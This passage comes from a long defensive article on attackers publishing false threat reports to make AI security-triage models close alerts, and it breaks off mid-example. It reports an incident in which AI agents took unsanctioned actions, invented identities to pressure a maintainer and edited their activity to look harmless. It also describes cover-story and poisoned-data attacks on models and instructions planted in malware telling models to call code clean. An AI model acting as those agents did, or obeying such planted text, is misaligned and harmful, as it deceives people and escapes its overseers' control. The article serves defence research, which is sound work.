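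Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases without a cover story. With cover stories, the attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining 27 at the first attempt, 37% within four attempts and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 was tested on 28 cases and closed four without a cover story. The attacker got it to close four of the other 24 (17%) at the first attempt and no more within four attempts, the most the budget allowed. Within four attempts, the attacker succeeded more than twice as often against flash-lite as against Gemini 4, though the Gemini 4 rate is based on only four cases.

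A fixed rule let both models close an alert only if their confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This cut the attacker's success rate to 30% within eight attempts against flash-lite and 8% within four attempts against Gemini 4. In Canale's complete pipeline, which limits the model's authority further, the same kind of attacker targeted seven attacks and removed none of them from the analysts' queue.

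Most cover stories backfired. Flash-lite called the case malicious in 85% of the attempts, and Gemini 4 did so in 81%. An attacker who keeps trying therefore leaves a trail of suspicious records, which Canale suggests using as a warning sign.

### What carries over to published reports

The main finding also applies to false reports. Canale's prompt already told the models to distrust every field, but cover stories still worked because they gave plausible information about the activity. A false report gives the same kind of information about a domain. Passing a test that uses fixed instructions is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist false reports.

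These success rates don't apply to a false report about the laptop's domain, partly because the models in both experiments saw evidence of the attack along with the false text. Pandey and Bhujang's records contained the attack itself, sometimes in the same field as the false text, and Canale's models could see the events that had raised the alert. With a false report about the domain, the system may see no such evidence unless it goes on to examine what the laptop did.

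A false report also looks less out of place than a false message in a log field. A message that appears to come from the organisation's own security manager doesn't belong in a field that outsiders fill in, so software that tracks who can write to each field could discount it without judging whether it is plausible. But published reports normally come from outside, so knowing that the officer's post came from the web doesn't distinguish it from an honest researcher's. The post also had room for a whole investigation, whereas a log field usually holds a sentence or two.

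In other respects, a report is the harder route. Text in a log field reaches the model with the alert, but a report must first turn up in a search or a feed. It is also public, so other researchers can object to it. Its author normally can't see the triage model's verdict and try again, as Canale's attacker could, so the first-attempt figures of 22% and 17% are a closer comparison than the 56% that flash-lite reached after eight tries.

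The lack of feedback isn't complete protection, however. Canale gave the cover stories written against the two Gemini models, unchanged, to a small Qwen model fine-tuned for triage. That model closed 28% of the attack cases with no added text and 36–40% with the cover stories.

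## Deciding how much an exonerating report should count

Suppose the officer's post is the only thing anyone has written about the laptop's domain. An analyst who can't tell whether the post is honest can still work out how much it should change the verdict, by comparing how likely such a post would be if the domain were malicious with how likely it would be if the domain were benign.

### The calculation

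Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(report | malicious) / P(report | benign).

The top line is the share of malicious domains that have a report of this kind, and the bottom line is the share of benign domains that have one. A ratio below 1 lowers suspicion, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. To apply the ratio, the analyst multiplies it by the odds, which are the chance that the domain is malicious divided by the chance that it is benign:

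odds after reading = odds before reading × LR.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of newly registered domains behind alerts are malicious, so the odds that one is malicious are 5 to 95 before anyone reads a report. Suppose also that exonerating reports exist for 2% of the malicious domains and 1% of the benign ones. Finding such a report then doubles the odds to 10 to 95, which raises the chance that the domain is malicious from 5% to about 9.5%.

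Of 100,000 such alerts, 5,000 involve malicious domains and 95,000 involve benign ones. Reports exist for 100 of the malicious domains and 950 of the benign ones, so an analyst reading one of these 1,050 reports has a 100 in 1,050 chance of looking at an attack. Malicious domains are more likely to have a report because attackers have a reason to publish one, which the owner of a harmless four-day-old domain rarely has.

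By contrast, a reader who assumes that authors are honest would expect a report to clear a malicious domain only by mistake, and only rarely. If that reader uses a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the chance that the domain is malicious falls from 5% to about 0.5%.

### When closing the alert pays

Whether 0.5% or 9.5% is low enough to close an alert depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose reviewing an alert counts as a loss of 1 and missing an attack as a loss of 100. If p is the chance of malice, closing the alert has an expected loss of 100p, so closing is better only when p is below 1%. The trusting reader, who estimates 0.5%, closes the alert, while the careful reader, who estimates 9.5%, reviews it. Closing all 1,050 alerts would miss 100 attacks, for a loss of 10,000, while reviewing them all would be a loss of 1,050.

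| Likelihood ratio | Chance of malice after reading (from 5%) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | Review |
| 1 | 5.0% | Review |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | Review |
| 0.19 | 1.0% | About even |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | Close |

Reports of this kind therefore justify closing an alert only if they are more than five times as common among benign domains as among malicious ones. If 1% of benign domains have such a report, closing becomes a mistake once attackers write one for about 1 in 500 of their own domains.

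This threshold assumes that a review always catches the attack. If reviews caught only half of attacks, closing the alert would be the better choice when the chance of an attack was below 2%. A cost of 100 for a missed attack is probably too low, though, since a serious intrusion can cost a company many thousands of times as much as an analyst's half hour. A higher cost lowers the threshold.

The starting chance that an alert is a true attack matters just as much. In the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, 0.01% of alerts were true attacks. Doubling the chance for an average alert there would raise it to 0.02%, still far below 1%. An exonerating report can change the decision only when other evidence has already made an alert worth reviewing, and an attacker most needs those alerts closed.

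### What real disputes suggest about the ratio

Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for threat reports about new domains. The nearest data come from *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large security vendor whose customers can dispute its verdicts on domains. Between 2019 and 2024, customers made 123,491 requests to change a verdict from malicious to benign. The vendor's researchers accepted 121,073 of them and rejected 2,418.

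The vendor also searches the web for pages that mention a disputed domain and might show that it is legitimate. Liu and colleagues found potential evidence of this kind for 55% of the accepted requests and 28% of the rejected ones. The ratio of 28% to 55% is about 0.5, which would lower the chance of malice in the example only to 2.6%.

Even 0.5 may be too high or too low. Under the vendor's guidelines, researchers accept a request when they find benign evidence online and no reliable malicious evidence. The benign evidence looks more informative than it is because it helped decide which requests counted as benign. On the other hand, many of the rejected domains belonged to real businesses whose websites attackers had broken into. Other pages mention such businesses, so the evidence may look less informative than it would be for an attacker's new domain, which would have fewer mentions unless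 the attacker supplied them.

The customers' own comments show how little a bare assertion is worth. About 6.8% of the accepted requests and 6.9% of the rejected ones simply claimed that the domain was clean, with no evidence, for a ratio of almost exactly 1. Customers cited clean results from VirusTotal or similar services in 8.5% of accepted requests and 2.9% of rejected ones. That ratio, about 0.34, would bring the example down to 1.8%, still above the threshold. (These percentages are rough, because the table of comments counts 4,708 rejected requests, almost twice as many as the paper's text.)

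Most of these customers were security staff at companies, with no obvious reason to lie. An attacker's claims deserve less.

### Why cheap claims carry little weight

A claim is informative to the extent that it would be harder to make if it were false than if it were true. The officer's claims about the browser extension would take the same few minutes to write whether or not they were true, so they are weak evidence that the writer is an honest investigator rather than an attacker.

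Some easily faked claims are poor evidence even though they are usually true. Liu and colleagues built a system that looks for pages vouching for a domain and counts them only if it can trace their credibility back to a government website. It failed to find trusted evidence for 21,048 of the accepted requests. In 13,443 of those cases, platforms such as Reddit and Instagram had evidence that the domain was benign, and manual checks suggested this evidence was valid. The researchers excluded it because attackers could easily forge it once they knew the system relied on it. A ratio measured before defenders automate the use of a source can therefore be too optimistic afterwards.

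Repetition can also make weak evidence look strong. An analyst can multiply ratios only when the findings are independent. Three independent findings with a ratio of 0.5 each would have a combined ratio of 0.125, which would lower the probability in the example to about 0.7%, low enough to close the alert. If all three come from one author who may be lying, they could all be false for the same reason, so the analyst should treat them as a single finding. The model in the Texas experiment failed to do this.

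### When an exonerating report is informative

An author with a reputation at stake can lower the ratio considerably. If a well-known researcher or security company clears a domain that later turns out to be part of an attack, customers and colleagues will find out who vouched for it. An attacker who invents an officer and a firm has no such reputation to lose. But the defender has to confirm that the known author really wrote the report, since an attacker can put any name on a blog post.

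Evidence that the defender can reproduce is better still, because it depends much less on the author's honesty. For example, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed a domain spelled "accesscan" in an advisory about Russian military hackers. In *CISA mixup of IOC domains*, Netresec points out that nobody seems ever to have registered that domain, and that a Google report lists the very similar "accesscam", so "accesscan" is probably a typing error. A defender can look up the registration history without trusting Netresec. The lookup would clear only the misspelled domain, and "accesscam" would remain suspicious.

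A denial from a domain's owner is much weaker. Expert Insights' *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings* describes MeetingTV's lawsuit against Koi, a security firm that had linked MeetingTV to a Chinese group. MeetingTV alleges that Koi based the link on a program its AI had invented, and that several vendors then blocked MeetingTV's domains. MeetingTV's filings contain no direct evidence that an AI produced the findings. Innocent and guilty owners would both dispute such a report, so the denial by itself has a likelihood ratio near 1. It is more useful to ask whether the named program exists, because someone other than MeetingTV can investigate that.

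The evidence also has to address the activity that triggered the alert. When Liu and colleagues ran their system on newly flagged domains for two months, it found trusted sources vouching for 6,571 of them. For 2,051 of those, the vouching was accurate but there was also confirmed malicious activity, and the researchers classified the domains as compromised. An analyst could have confirmed that a respectable company owned one of those domains and still closed an alert about a real attack.

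### Whether attackers would do it

Searches of the web, news coverage and research papers in early December 2026 found no documented case of this exact attack. The closest example is still the front-running test by Jia and colleagues, which took place in a laboratory. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring, but a successful attack would leave the alert closed and give nobody a reason to reopen it.

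*ARBITRA* (2026), a study of how models extract facts from tampered threat reports, uses a related threat model that it describes as grounded in documented cases of manipulation. However, its attacker alters reports before a model processes them and doesn't need to publish a new one. Cases where attackers have carried out parts of the process help in judging whether they would go to the trouble of publishing a false report.

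#### Posing as security researchers

*New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) describes a fake security-research operation that Google's Threat Analysis Group attributed to a government-backed entity in North Korea. The operators ran a research blog and several Twitter accounts that promoted the blog and repeated one another's posts. The blog analysed software flaws that were already public. It also carried guest posts by real researchers who didn't know whom they were writing for, so a genuine name on a report doesn't establish that its publisher is genuine.

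The operators also posted a video of what they claimed was a working attack on Windows Defender. When viewers pointed out that it was fake, the operators used a second account to insist that it was real. A triage system that counted how many accounts supported the claim would have counted the same operators twice.

The operators wanted to infect the researchers' computers. They offered to collaborate and sent a programming project containing malware, and several people's machines were infected after they visited the blog. Weidemann doesn't describe any attempt to clear a domain or influence an AI system, but the campaign shows that a state-backed group will spend months building the kind of identity that a false report needs, even to reach a fairly small number of targets.

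#### Disputing published findings

Microsoft and the governments of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) has published technical reports disputing this. CVERC's *Volt Typhoon* (2024) argues that it is more likely a criminal group.

The argument starts from 29 malware samples that Microsoft and the five governments had published. CVERC found 13 of them on VirusTotal and linked those to five network addresses. It then found the same addresses in a report by the security company ThreatMon on a ransomware gang called Dark Power. They were in a list hidden beneath the picture on the back cover. A reader can repeat several of these steps, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them because unrelated programs can contact the same address.

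In a second report in July 2024, CVERC cited an anonymous source who said that ThreatMon had removed the addresses under pressure from US intelligence. According to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, ThreatMon's chief technology officer called the allegation "entirely false and baseless" and said the company had removed the addresses because later analysis suggested they might be wrong. Trellix, another company whose work CVERC cited, told The Record that its research didn't support a link between the two groups (*Beijing accused of misusing Western research*). Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) reports that a Chinese embassy official sent the report to the fact-checkers unprompted, then declined to address ThreatMon's objection.

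CVERC (2024) published a third report that October. *China's Influence Ops*, by the security company SentinelOne, interprets the report as an attempt to weaken support for US surveillance powers and to push foreign technology out of Chinese government systems.

Unlike a false exonerating report, these reports dispute who carried out the attacks, and a model that accepted them in full would still treat the addresses as belonging to criminals. An official body also published them openly, well after others had exposed the group. Like the Texas post, they use real indicators and a real service, VirusTotal, to support a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify.

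Companies can expose a false claim by objecting when it misuses their work, as Trellix and ThreatMon did within three days of the July report. The officer's post cited no other company's research on the domain, so no company would have had the same reason to object.

#### Writing for AI analysts

Attackers have also begun to write text for AI systems used in defence. In 2026 the security company ESET found a malicious script, used against a target in Ukraine, with a comment that asked for help with a nuclear weapon. The comment did nothing when the script ran. It was apparently meant to make an AI code scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and attributed the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* notes that this group has handed targets to Sandworm,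 a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

GuardBreaker tries to stop the analysis without arguing that the script is innocent. ESET also describes a malicious software package that more closely resembles a false report. It contained an instruction for any model reading it to disregard the malicious code and report the package as clean. That attacker wanted the same verdict as the officer but tried to get it by giving an order. In both cases, the text was inside the malicious file, where a defender has good reason to distrust it. ESET doesn't say whether either attempt worked.

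These attackers had evidently considered that a model might evaluate their work. Publishing an argument on a website instead of putting an instruction in a file would take some planning but no new technical skill.

#### Inventing supporters

An AI agent can now do some of the work of creating false identities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet (*Incident Report*, 2026). Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

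In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent believed it was dealing with real people, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

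The agent was trying to get a person to approve code. It published no threat report and had no domain to clear. The incident still matters for the likelihood ratio because inventing several people who agree used to take a lot of human effort. If an agent can do it as a side task, neither the number of supporters nor the apparent effort behind their profiles is good evidence of honesty.

#### Manipulating a domain's reputation

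In February 2026, an attacker used the security industry's data sharing to get an innocent domain blocked. Raznet's *Attack Without a Hack* includes an account by the operators of MahsaAlert, a site that warns Iranians about arrests and other dangers. The attacker built working malware that contacted the site's domain as though it were a control server, although the server only ever returned the site's ordinary home page. The attacker then uploaded the malware to VirusTotal. Within 48 hours, according to the operators, security companies around the world had labelled the domain malicious, and firewalls began blocking it.

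The operators say that once two or three vendors had flagged the domain, others treated those flags as independent confirmation. They expected that getting every vendor to withdraw its label would take three to six months, so they moved to a new address. This is the victims' account, and their suspicion that a state-linked Iranian attacker was responsible is unproven. However, Filterwatch's *Iran's Cyber Threat Intelligence From Massacre to War* (2026) also lists the case as "domain poisoning".

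The attack made a harmless domain look malicious, which is the reverse of what a false exonerating report does. It also needed real malware, whereas the officer needed only a blog post. But it shows that someone was willing to plant false evidence about a domain in sources that defenders share, and that many companies acted on that evidence.

### Choosing a ratio for an unknown author

These cases strongly suggest that attackers could produce a convincing false report, but how often they would bother is much less clear. In their two-month trial, Liu and colleagues searched the web for about 1.07 million flagged domains, and 98.5% of the searches found nothing. Reports written by attackers are therefore probably much rarer than the 2% in the example. But honest reports clearing new domains may also be much rarer than 1%, and how much a report should count depends only on the ratio between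 the two rates.

An average over all malicious domains would also be misleading. The vendor in that study detects 1.6 million new ones a day. An attacker who discards domains by the thousand won't write a false report about each, but a group preparing one domain for one valuable target might well write one. A SOC that worries mainly about such groups should expect a ratio above that average. The ratio will rise if more triage systems close alerts because of published reports.

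With so little data, a sensible default for a report from an unknown author with no reproducible evidence is a ratio of 1. The report then does not change the estimated chance of malice, which in the example stays at 5%, and the alert goes to an analyst. The post can still suggest something to investigate, such as whether the browser extension exists. However, under this default, honest reports by unknown researchers save no work until someone confirms their claims.

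## Checking whether a report is genuine

Software can score a report's text in seconds, but there is little evidence that false reports read differently from honest ones. Checking who published a report and whether its claims are true takes longer, but worked much better in the one large experiment close to this problem, which used scientific data rather than threat reports.

### Whether people can tell from the text

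Researchers were generating convincing false threat reports before ChatGPT existed. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an early and very small OpenAI model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about hacking groups. Given an opening sentence, the model continued it with plausible and often false details. One passage described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

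Ten specialists sorted 28 generated samples of threat intelligence and 28 genuine ones. They got 47.5% right and accepted 78.5% of the generated samples as genuine, according to *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025). The paper's own test was similar and used a small model trained on an ordinary desktop computer. Its 21 participants, about half professionals and the rest cybersecurity students, judged 100 short samples and averaged 49.95% correct, about the same as guessing. A student got the highest score, 61%. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) also found that people couldn't distinguish generated threat intelligence from genuine threat intelligence, whether or not they had a computer science background.

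Some language models did much better than people on the same 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%, while GPT-4o scored 52% and Llama 4 66%. Pietrzak and colleagues also trained their own detector, which was 98.5% accurate on test data resembling its training data. On the 100 samples, it caught every generated sample but wrongly flagged 32% of the real ones.

These are all older models, and newer ones may do even better. But they were detecting whether text was machine-written, which doesn't show whether a report is false. Many honest researchers draft their reports with a language model, and an attacker can write a false report by hand.

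Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of attackers and 60% of honest authors use a model to write, and that a detector performs as well as Gemini did, flagging 92% of machine-written reports and 18% of human-written ones. It would flag about 85% of the false reports and 62% of the honest ones. In the earlier example, 5% of the domains are malicious, and a report from an unknown author doesn't by itself change that probability. A flag would raise it to 6.7%, and no flag would lower it to 2.1%. An analyst would review the alert either way, because closing it is the better choice only below 1%.

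### What the 97% figure measures

*False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) reports attacks on systems that collect threat intelligence, with false-positive rates of 97% for a specialised classifier and 75% for ChatGPT-4o. The classifiers had to decide whether a text was about security, not whether it was true, so these rates don't measure how often such systems mistake false reports for genuine ones.

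The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 11,074 security-related tweets so that they still looked like security notices but no longer concerned security. For example, an announcement of a software upgrade might use the layout of a vulnerability record. Three security professionals removed the least convincing texts, which left 9,734. When used as a classifier, GPT-4o wrongly accepted most of these as security-related, even though it had written them, and the newer GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. Longer passages based on real threat reports gave similar results.

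The officer's post about the browser extension concerns security, so a perfect classifier of this kind would accept it. The experiment does show that models can rely more on vocabulary and layout than on meaning, which is a reason not to treat a report's professional look as a sign of quality. Shafee and colleagues conclude that systems need a separate step to verify what they collect.

### A tool that combines text with lookups

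*An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris) describes VeraCTI, a tool for checking threat reports. VeraCTI uses a language model to pick out a report's main claims and indicators and search the web for articles that support or contradict them. It also looks up the indicators in services such as VirusTotal. It then combines the results with a judgement of the report's source and internal consistency to estimate how likely the report is to be misleading.

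The test set had 50 authentic reports, 50 wholly generated ones and 50 authentic ones that the researchers had partly altered. VeraCTI's overall F1 score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a tool's labels that are correct with the share of each class that it finds. VeraCTI scored 0.95 on the generated reports but only 0.79 on the altered ones, which kept most of their true content. The officer's post is more like the altered reports, because it surrounds a false conclusion with details that may well be accurate.

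VeraCTI's mistakes are also discouraging for anyone checking a report on a new domain. It sometimes labelled authentic reports false because they described threats that other sources hadn't covered yet, and sometimes accepted generated reports that included verifiable facts.

VeraCTI's rules also suit reports that raise an alarm. If a report calls an address malicious but the reputation services list it as benign or have no record of it, VeraCTI treats the mismatch as a warning sign. Those services will usually have no record of a four-day-old domain, so the tool would raise the same warning about an honest exonerating report and a false one. A team could reverse the rule so that a clean lookup counts in favour of an exonerating report, but then the officer's post would get credit for its clean VirusTotal result.

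### The poisoned-dataset experiments

The best evidence for checking origin and facts comes from a 2026 paper by Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah. *Distributed Denial of Science* studies an attack in which someone downloads a public dataset, alters it to support a false conclusion and uploads the altered copy to a data-sharing site with a misleading description. An AI agent doing honest research may then find and use it. Like the officer's post, the dataset contains false information but no instructions to the model.

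The researchers tested three agents: Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). The five research topics included hiring discrimination, police traffic stops and self-driving car safety. For each topic, one researcher made two poisoned datasets that supported opposite conclusions, and another wrote three versions of a research request that didn't mention any dataset. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs. To keep the poisoned data off the open internet, they stored it in private repositories that they made look public to the agents.

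The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56% of runs, meaning the false findings reached the agent's write-up with no caveat. Gemini was the most vulnerable at 62.0%, followed by Claude at 55.3% and Codex at 31.3%. Datasets supporting opposite conclusions worked about equally well.

Agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and in most of those they attributed it to an honest error. Asking agents for a more critical analysis made the attack succeed less often, partly because they downloaded the dataset less often, but didn't reliably improve detection.

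The agents also made the false data seem more credible than it was. One said that a poisoned dataset came from a preregistered study, which was untrue and was not in the dataset's description. In other runs, agents repeated the attacker's criticisms of the genuine dataset and doubted it instead of the poisoned one. A triage model could also make the officer's post seem more credible, for instance by describing the invented firm as well known.

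#### A sceptical persona and a provenance audit

In a second set of 450 runs, the researchers compared two defences with an undefended baseline. One was a persona: they told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added a provenance audit to the persona. Provenance is the record of who produced a piece of information and how it reached the system. The audit had the agent carry out five checks on each dataset and combine them into a risk rating:

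- whether credible publications cite the dataset
- whether downloads, stars and similar markers suggest that other people use it
- whether simple statistics reveal anomalies, such as impossible values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same subject
- whether someone may have manipulated it deliberately

| Share of 150 runs in each condition | Baseline | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
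| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Attack succeeded fully or partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs with the persona, but in none with the audit. The remaining 8.7% under the audit were partial successes, in which false findings got into the results but the agent added a caveat or noticed something wrong. A triage system would need a way to handle such cases, because a caveat in the explanation doesn't help if the model closes the alert anyway.

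The persona mostly made agents cautious about their conclusions after they had analysed the false data, while the audit more often stopped them from using the data at all. However, the audit also led to wrong advice against using a legitimate dataset in three cases, or 2% of runs. Gyevnár and colleagues blame these errors on how the agents combined the five checks, since the datasets did contain real statistical anomalies.

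The agents often disagreed about which datasets were suspect. When a dataset counted as flagged if any of the three agents flagged it, detection under the audit rose by about 19 percentage points. A SOC could similarly have a model from another company repeat its checks, though each extra model may add false alarms.

#### Which checks did the work

The researchers then analysed which check results best predicted a high-risk rating. Disagreement with other datasets was the strongest predictor. A worse score on this check multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648, compared with 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for missing citations and 30 for weak social markers. The explicit warning about manipulation was not a leading predictor, but the researchers suspect that it made the agents more willing to consider manipulation when they found a problem on another check.

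These figures describe how the agents arrived at their ratings, so they don't show how well any check would work alone. The attacker also didn't know about the audit, and one who did might have uploaded several altered datasets that agreed with one another.

### What changes when the subject is a domain

A SOC that copied the audit exactly would lose its two best predictors, comparison with other data and anomalies in the numbers. An agent studying traffic stops can find other data on them, but there may be no other report on a domain registered four days ago, and a blog post contains few numbers to test. The remaining checks rely on citations and popularity, which are the easiest signals to fake. For example, the North Korean operators who posed as security researchers used several accounts to promote their blog.

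*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found the same dependence on honest sources when it tested security agents that read published write-ups, some of them poisoned. Retrieving several sources substantially reduced how often the agents adopted a false claim when correct documents existed, but it helped much less when no authoritative source contradicted the claim.

But a SOC can compare the officer's account with its own records of what the domain and the laptop did. The attacker can write anything about the domain, but any malware that uses it has to run on the laptop and send or receive data. This comparison is the closest equivalent to checking one dataset against another. It can fail, because a careful attacker can make malicious traffic look like a software update.

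### A checklist for an exonerating report

The checks below adapt the audit to a report that calls a domain harmless. They start with the SOC's own evidence, which is the hardest for an outside author to fake.

| Question | Where to look | What counts against the report | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation's traffic fit the explanation? | Logs from the laptop and the network | The wrong program opened the connection, or machines without the named software also contact the domain | Malware can imitate ordinary traffic |
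| Does the named software use the domain? | A copy from the maker or an official store, run on an isolated machine | The software never refers to the domain or contacts it | Something else on the laptop may use it too |
| Do the dates fit? | Registration records, certificate logs and the first contact in the SOC's own logs | The author describes events from before the domain existed | An attacker can wait before publishing |
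| Who controls the domain? | Registration records, certificates and the software maker's documentation | The maker says the domain isn't theirs | An attacker may have broken into a legitimate domain |
| Who wrote the report? | Contact details found without using the report | The named firm or author denies writing it, or has no history outside it | A real researcher can be mistaken or deceived |
| Does anyone else independently agree? | The original evidence behind other reports | Every other report repeats this one | Independent researchers can make the same mistake |

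The team should also ask outright whether someone might have planted the report.

#### Registration records and certificates

A public registration lookup normally gives a domain's registration date and the company that handled the registration. It often hides the owner's name, so it is better for checking dates than for identifying the owner. If the officer describes weeks of false alarms about a domain registered four days ago, the story can't be right unless the domain had an earlier registration. The team should check for one before rejecting the report, since a domain can expire and find a new owner. In that case, the officer might be accurately describing the previous owner's site.

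Public logs also show when a website certificate was issued and which domains it covers, and they include nearly all the certificates that major browsers accept. An ordinary certificate like the officer's is weak evidence, but one that covers both the new domain and the software maker's well-known one is more useful, because the issuer should have confirmed that the applicant controlled both. The team still needs to check that a hosting company didn't put several unrelated customers on one certificate.

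The absence of such a link proves little, because many companies get a separate certificate for each domain.

#### The software and the laptop's traffic

A browser extension that updates from outside the browser's official store normally has its update address in a configuration file. If the officer had named the extension, the team could get a copy from its maker and check whether that file contains the domain.

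The agent needs to check whether a particular extension on the laptop contacts this domain. Finding a self-updating extension would confirm nothing by itself, because the laptop probably has one anyway.

The officer's explanation can be checked against the laptop's logs, even without the extension's name. The browser should normally open the connection to update an extension, so if a script opened it, the explanation doesn't fit. If the browser opened it, the explanation is still possible, but a malicious extension or web page could also be the cause.

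The team can compare the laptop with other machines too. If forty laptops have the same extensions and only this one contacts the domain, an extension update becomes a less likely explanation. Encryption will usually hide what the laptop sent, but the logs may still show how much it sent and how often. An update should mostly download data, so a large upload would need another explanation. The team should also check whether the laptop started any unfamiliar programs soon after the connection.

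#### Reputation services

Reputation lookups are a secondary check because a clean result is weak evidence that a new domain is safe. The result can also depend heavily on which service the team uses. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence Accuracy Completeness Relevance and Freshness* calculated a weighted verdict for each of 600 indicators in February 2025. These verdicts matched AlienVault's for 87.4% of the indicators, VirusTotal's for 79.4%, and MetaDefender's for only 39.6%. A malicious flag is still worth investigating, though vendors sometimes copy one another's mistakes, as the operators of MahsaAlert believe happened to them.

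#### Recording and combining the results

It is safer to record each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unverified than to add the results into a single score, because several easy passes could outweigh one serious failure. The officer's post, for example, might pass the checks on dates, certificate and reputation and still be false. If an important claim is contradicted, the alert goes to an analyst, however many other claims are confirmed. An unverified claim does not change the estimate.

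*Poisoned Playbooks* supports separating claims in this way. When agents were prompted to distinguish claims they could verify using the available files from those they couldn't, they correctly marked the poisoned claims as unverified or unsupported in some settings and returned to the evidence they had.

A model that runs these checks should attach the record that supports each answer, such as the registration entry or the log line. Otherwise it might invent a confirmation, as the research agent did with the preregistered study. Ordinary software can fetch the records directly from the registry or the SIEM, so the model never follows a link supplied in the report. Those sources can also be wrong, and *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) points out that models often accept false data from a single faulty tool. If the decision depends on one lookup, it is worth repeating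 that lookup through an unrelated service.

The team can check the author and the named software once, when it adds the report to the collection, and store the results with the report. The team has to check the traffic again for each alert, because an attacker can take over a domain that was harmless when the report was published.

An analyst would do most of the traffic check for an unexplained alert anyway. But a report that names the software gives the analyst a specific explanation to test, and if that explanation holds up, later alerts about the same software should be quicker to investigate.

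## Ranking reports by the credibility of their sources

Checking a report's claims takes time, so Jia and colleagues looked for a signal that software could compute in advance for every document in a collection. Their method, AuthRank, scores how much support a report has from other documents and from its author's earlier work. It doesn't judge whether the report is true. With AuthRank switched on, the model in the Texas experiment answered "unknown" about the officer's domain instead of "benign".

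### How AuthRank computes a score

AuthRank adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if many other pages link to it, especially pages that score highly themselves. Threat reports seldom link to one another as clearly as web pages do, and an author may cite a report only to refute it. Jia and colleagues therefore use a language model, Gemma 2 27B, to infer the links.

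The model compares two documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older one's claims. That rating becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older one. To save computing time, the system compares only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, though the first run can still take a few hours. The researchers also tried linking individual claims, which separated honest from false material well, but they had trouble converting the claim scores back into document scores. All their published results use the inferred links between documents.

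Only a later document can support an earlier one. A report published this morning therefore has no support yet, whoever wrote it.

PageRank then gives each document d_i a score α(d_i):

α(d_i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ_j (w_ji / W_j) × α(d_j).

Here n is the number of documents, and the sum covers every document d_j that builds on d_i. The weight of the link from d_j to d_i is w_ji, and W_j is the total weight of the links from d_j to older documents. The damping factor β is 0.85. Every document starts with the same small score and passes 85% of its score to the documents it builds on, divided according to the weights.

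Old documents have had longer to collect links, so AuthRank reduces their scores. It multiplies each score by

τ = 1 if t ≤ r, and τ = max(0, 1 − λ(t − r)) if t > r,

where t is the document's age in months, r is a grace period and λ is 0.01. After the grace period, a document loses one percentage point of its original score each month.

AuthRank next adds a term for author credibility. An author's credibility is the average time-decayed score of their earlier documents, and a document with several authors gets the average of their credibility scores. This gives a new report by an established author a higher starting score.

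Finally, the system adds the time-decayed score and the author credibility to get a total s for each document, and rescales the totals:

R = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

The weakest document in the collection gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. Each score depends on the other documents in the collection, so a cutoff of 0.3 that works for one collection may not work for another.

For each question, the system first picks the 2k documents most similar to it, twice as many as it needs. It then ranks those by authority score and gives the model the top k, along with their scores and instructions to consider them. Jia and colleagues chose two steps because a single weighted sum of similarity and authority can let a prestigious document displace a more relevant one. For agents, they suggest attaching the score to each document so the agent can consult it at every step.

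### A five-document example

Suppose a small collection contains the officer's post and four honest documents. A security company published a report on fake update sites 22 months ago, and a government advisory built on it 10 months ago. A second company published an analysis 8 months ago that built on both, with a weight of 0.6 for the advisory and 0.3 for the old report. This week the first company published another report, which builds on the analysis. The officer's post is also new, but it has no links to any other document.

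With five documents, each starts with 0.15/5 = 0.03. Nobody has built on the new report or the officer's post, so both stay at 0.03. The other scores follow from the newest document to the oldest:

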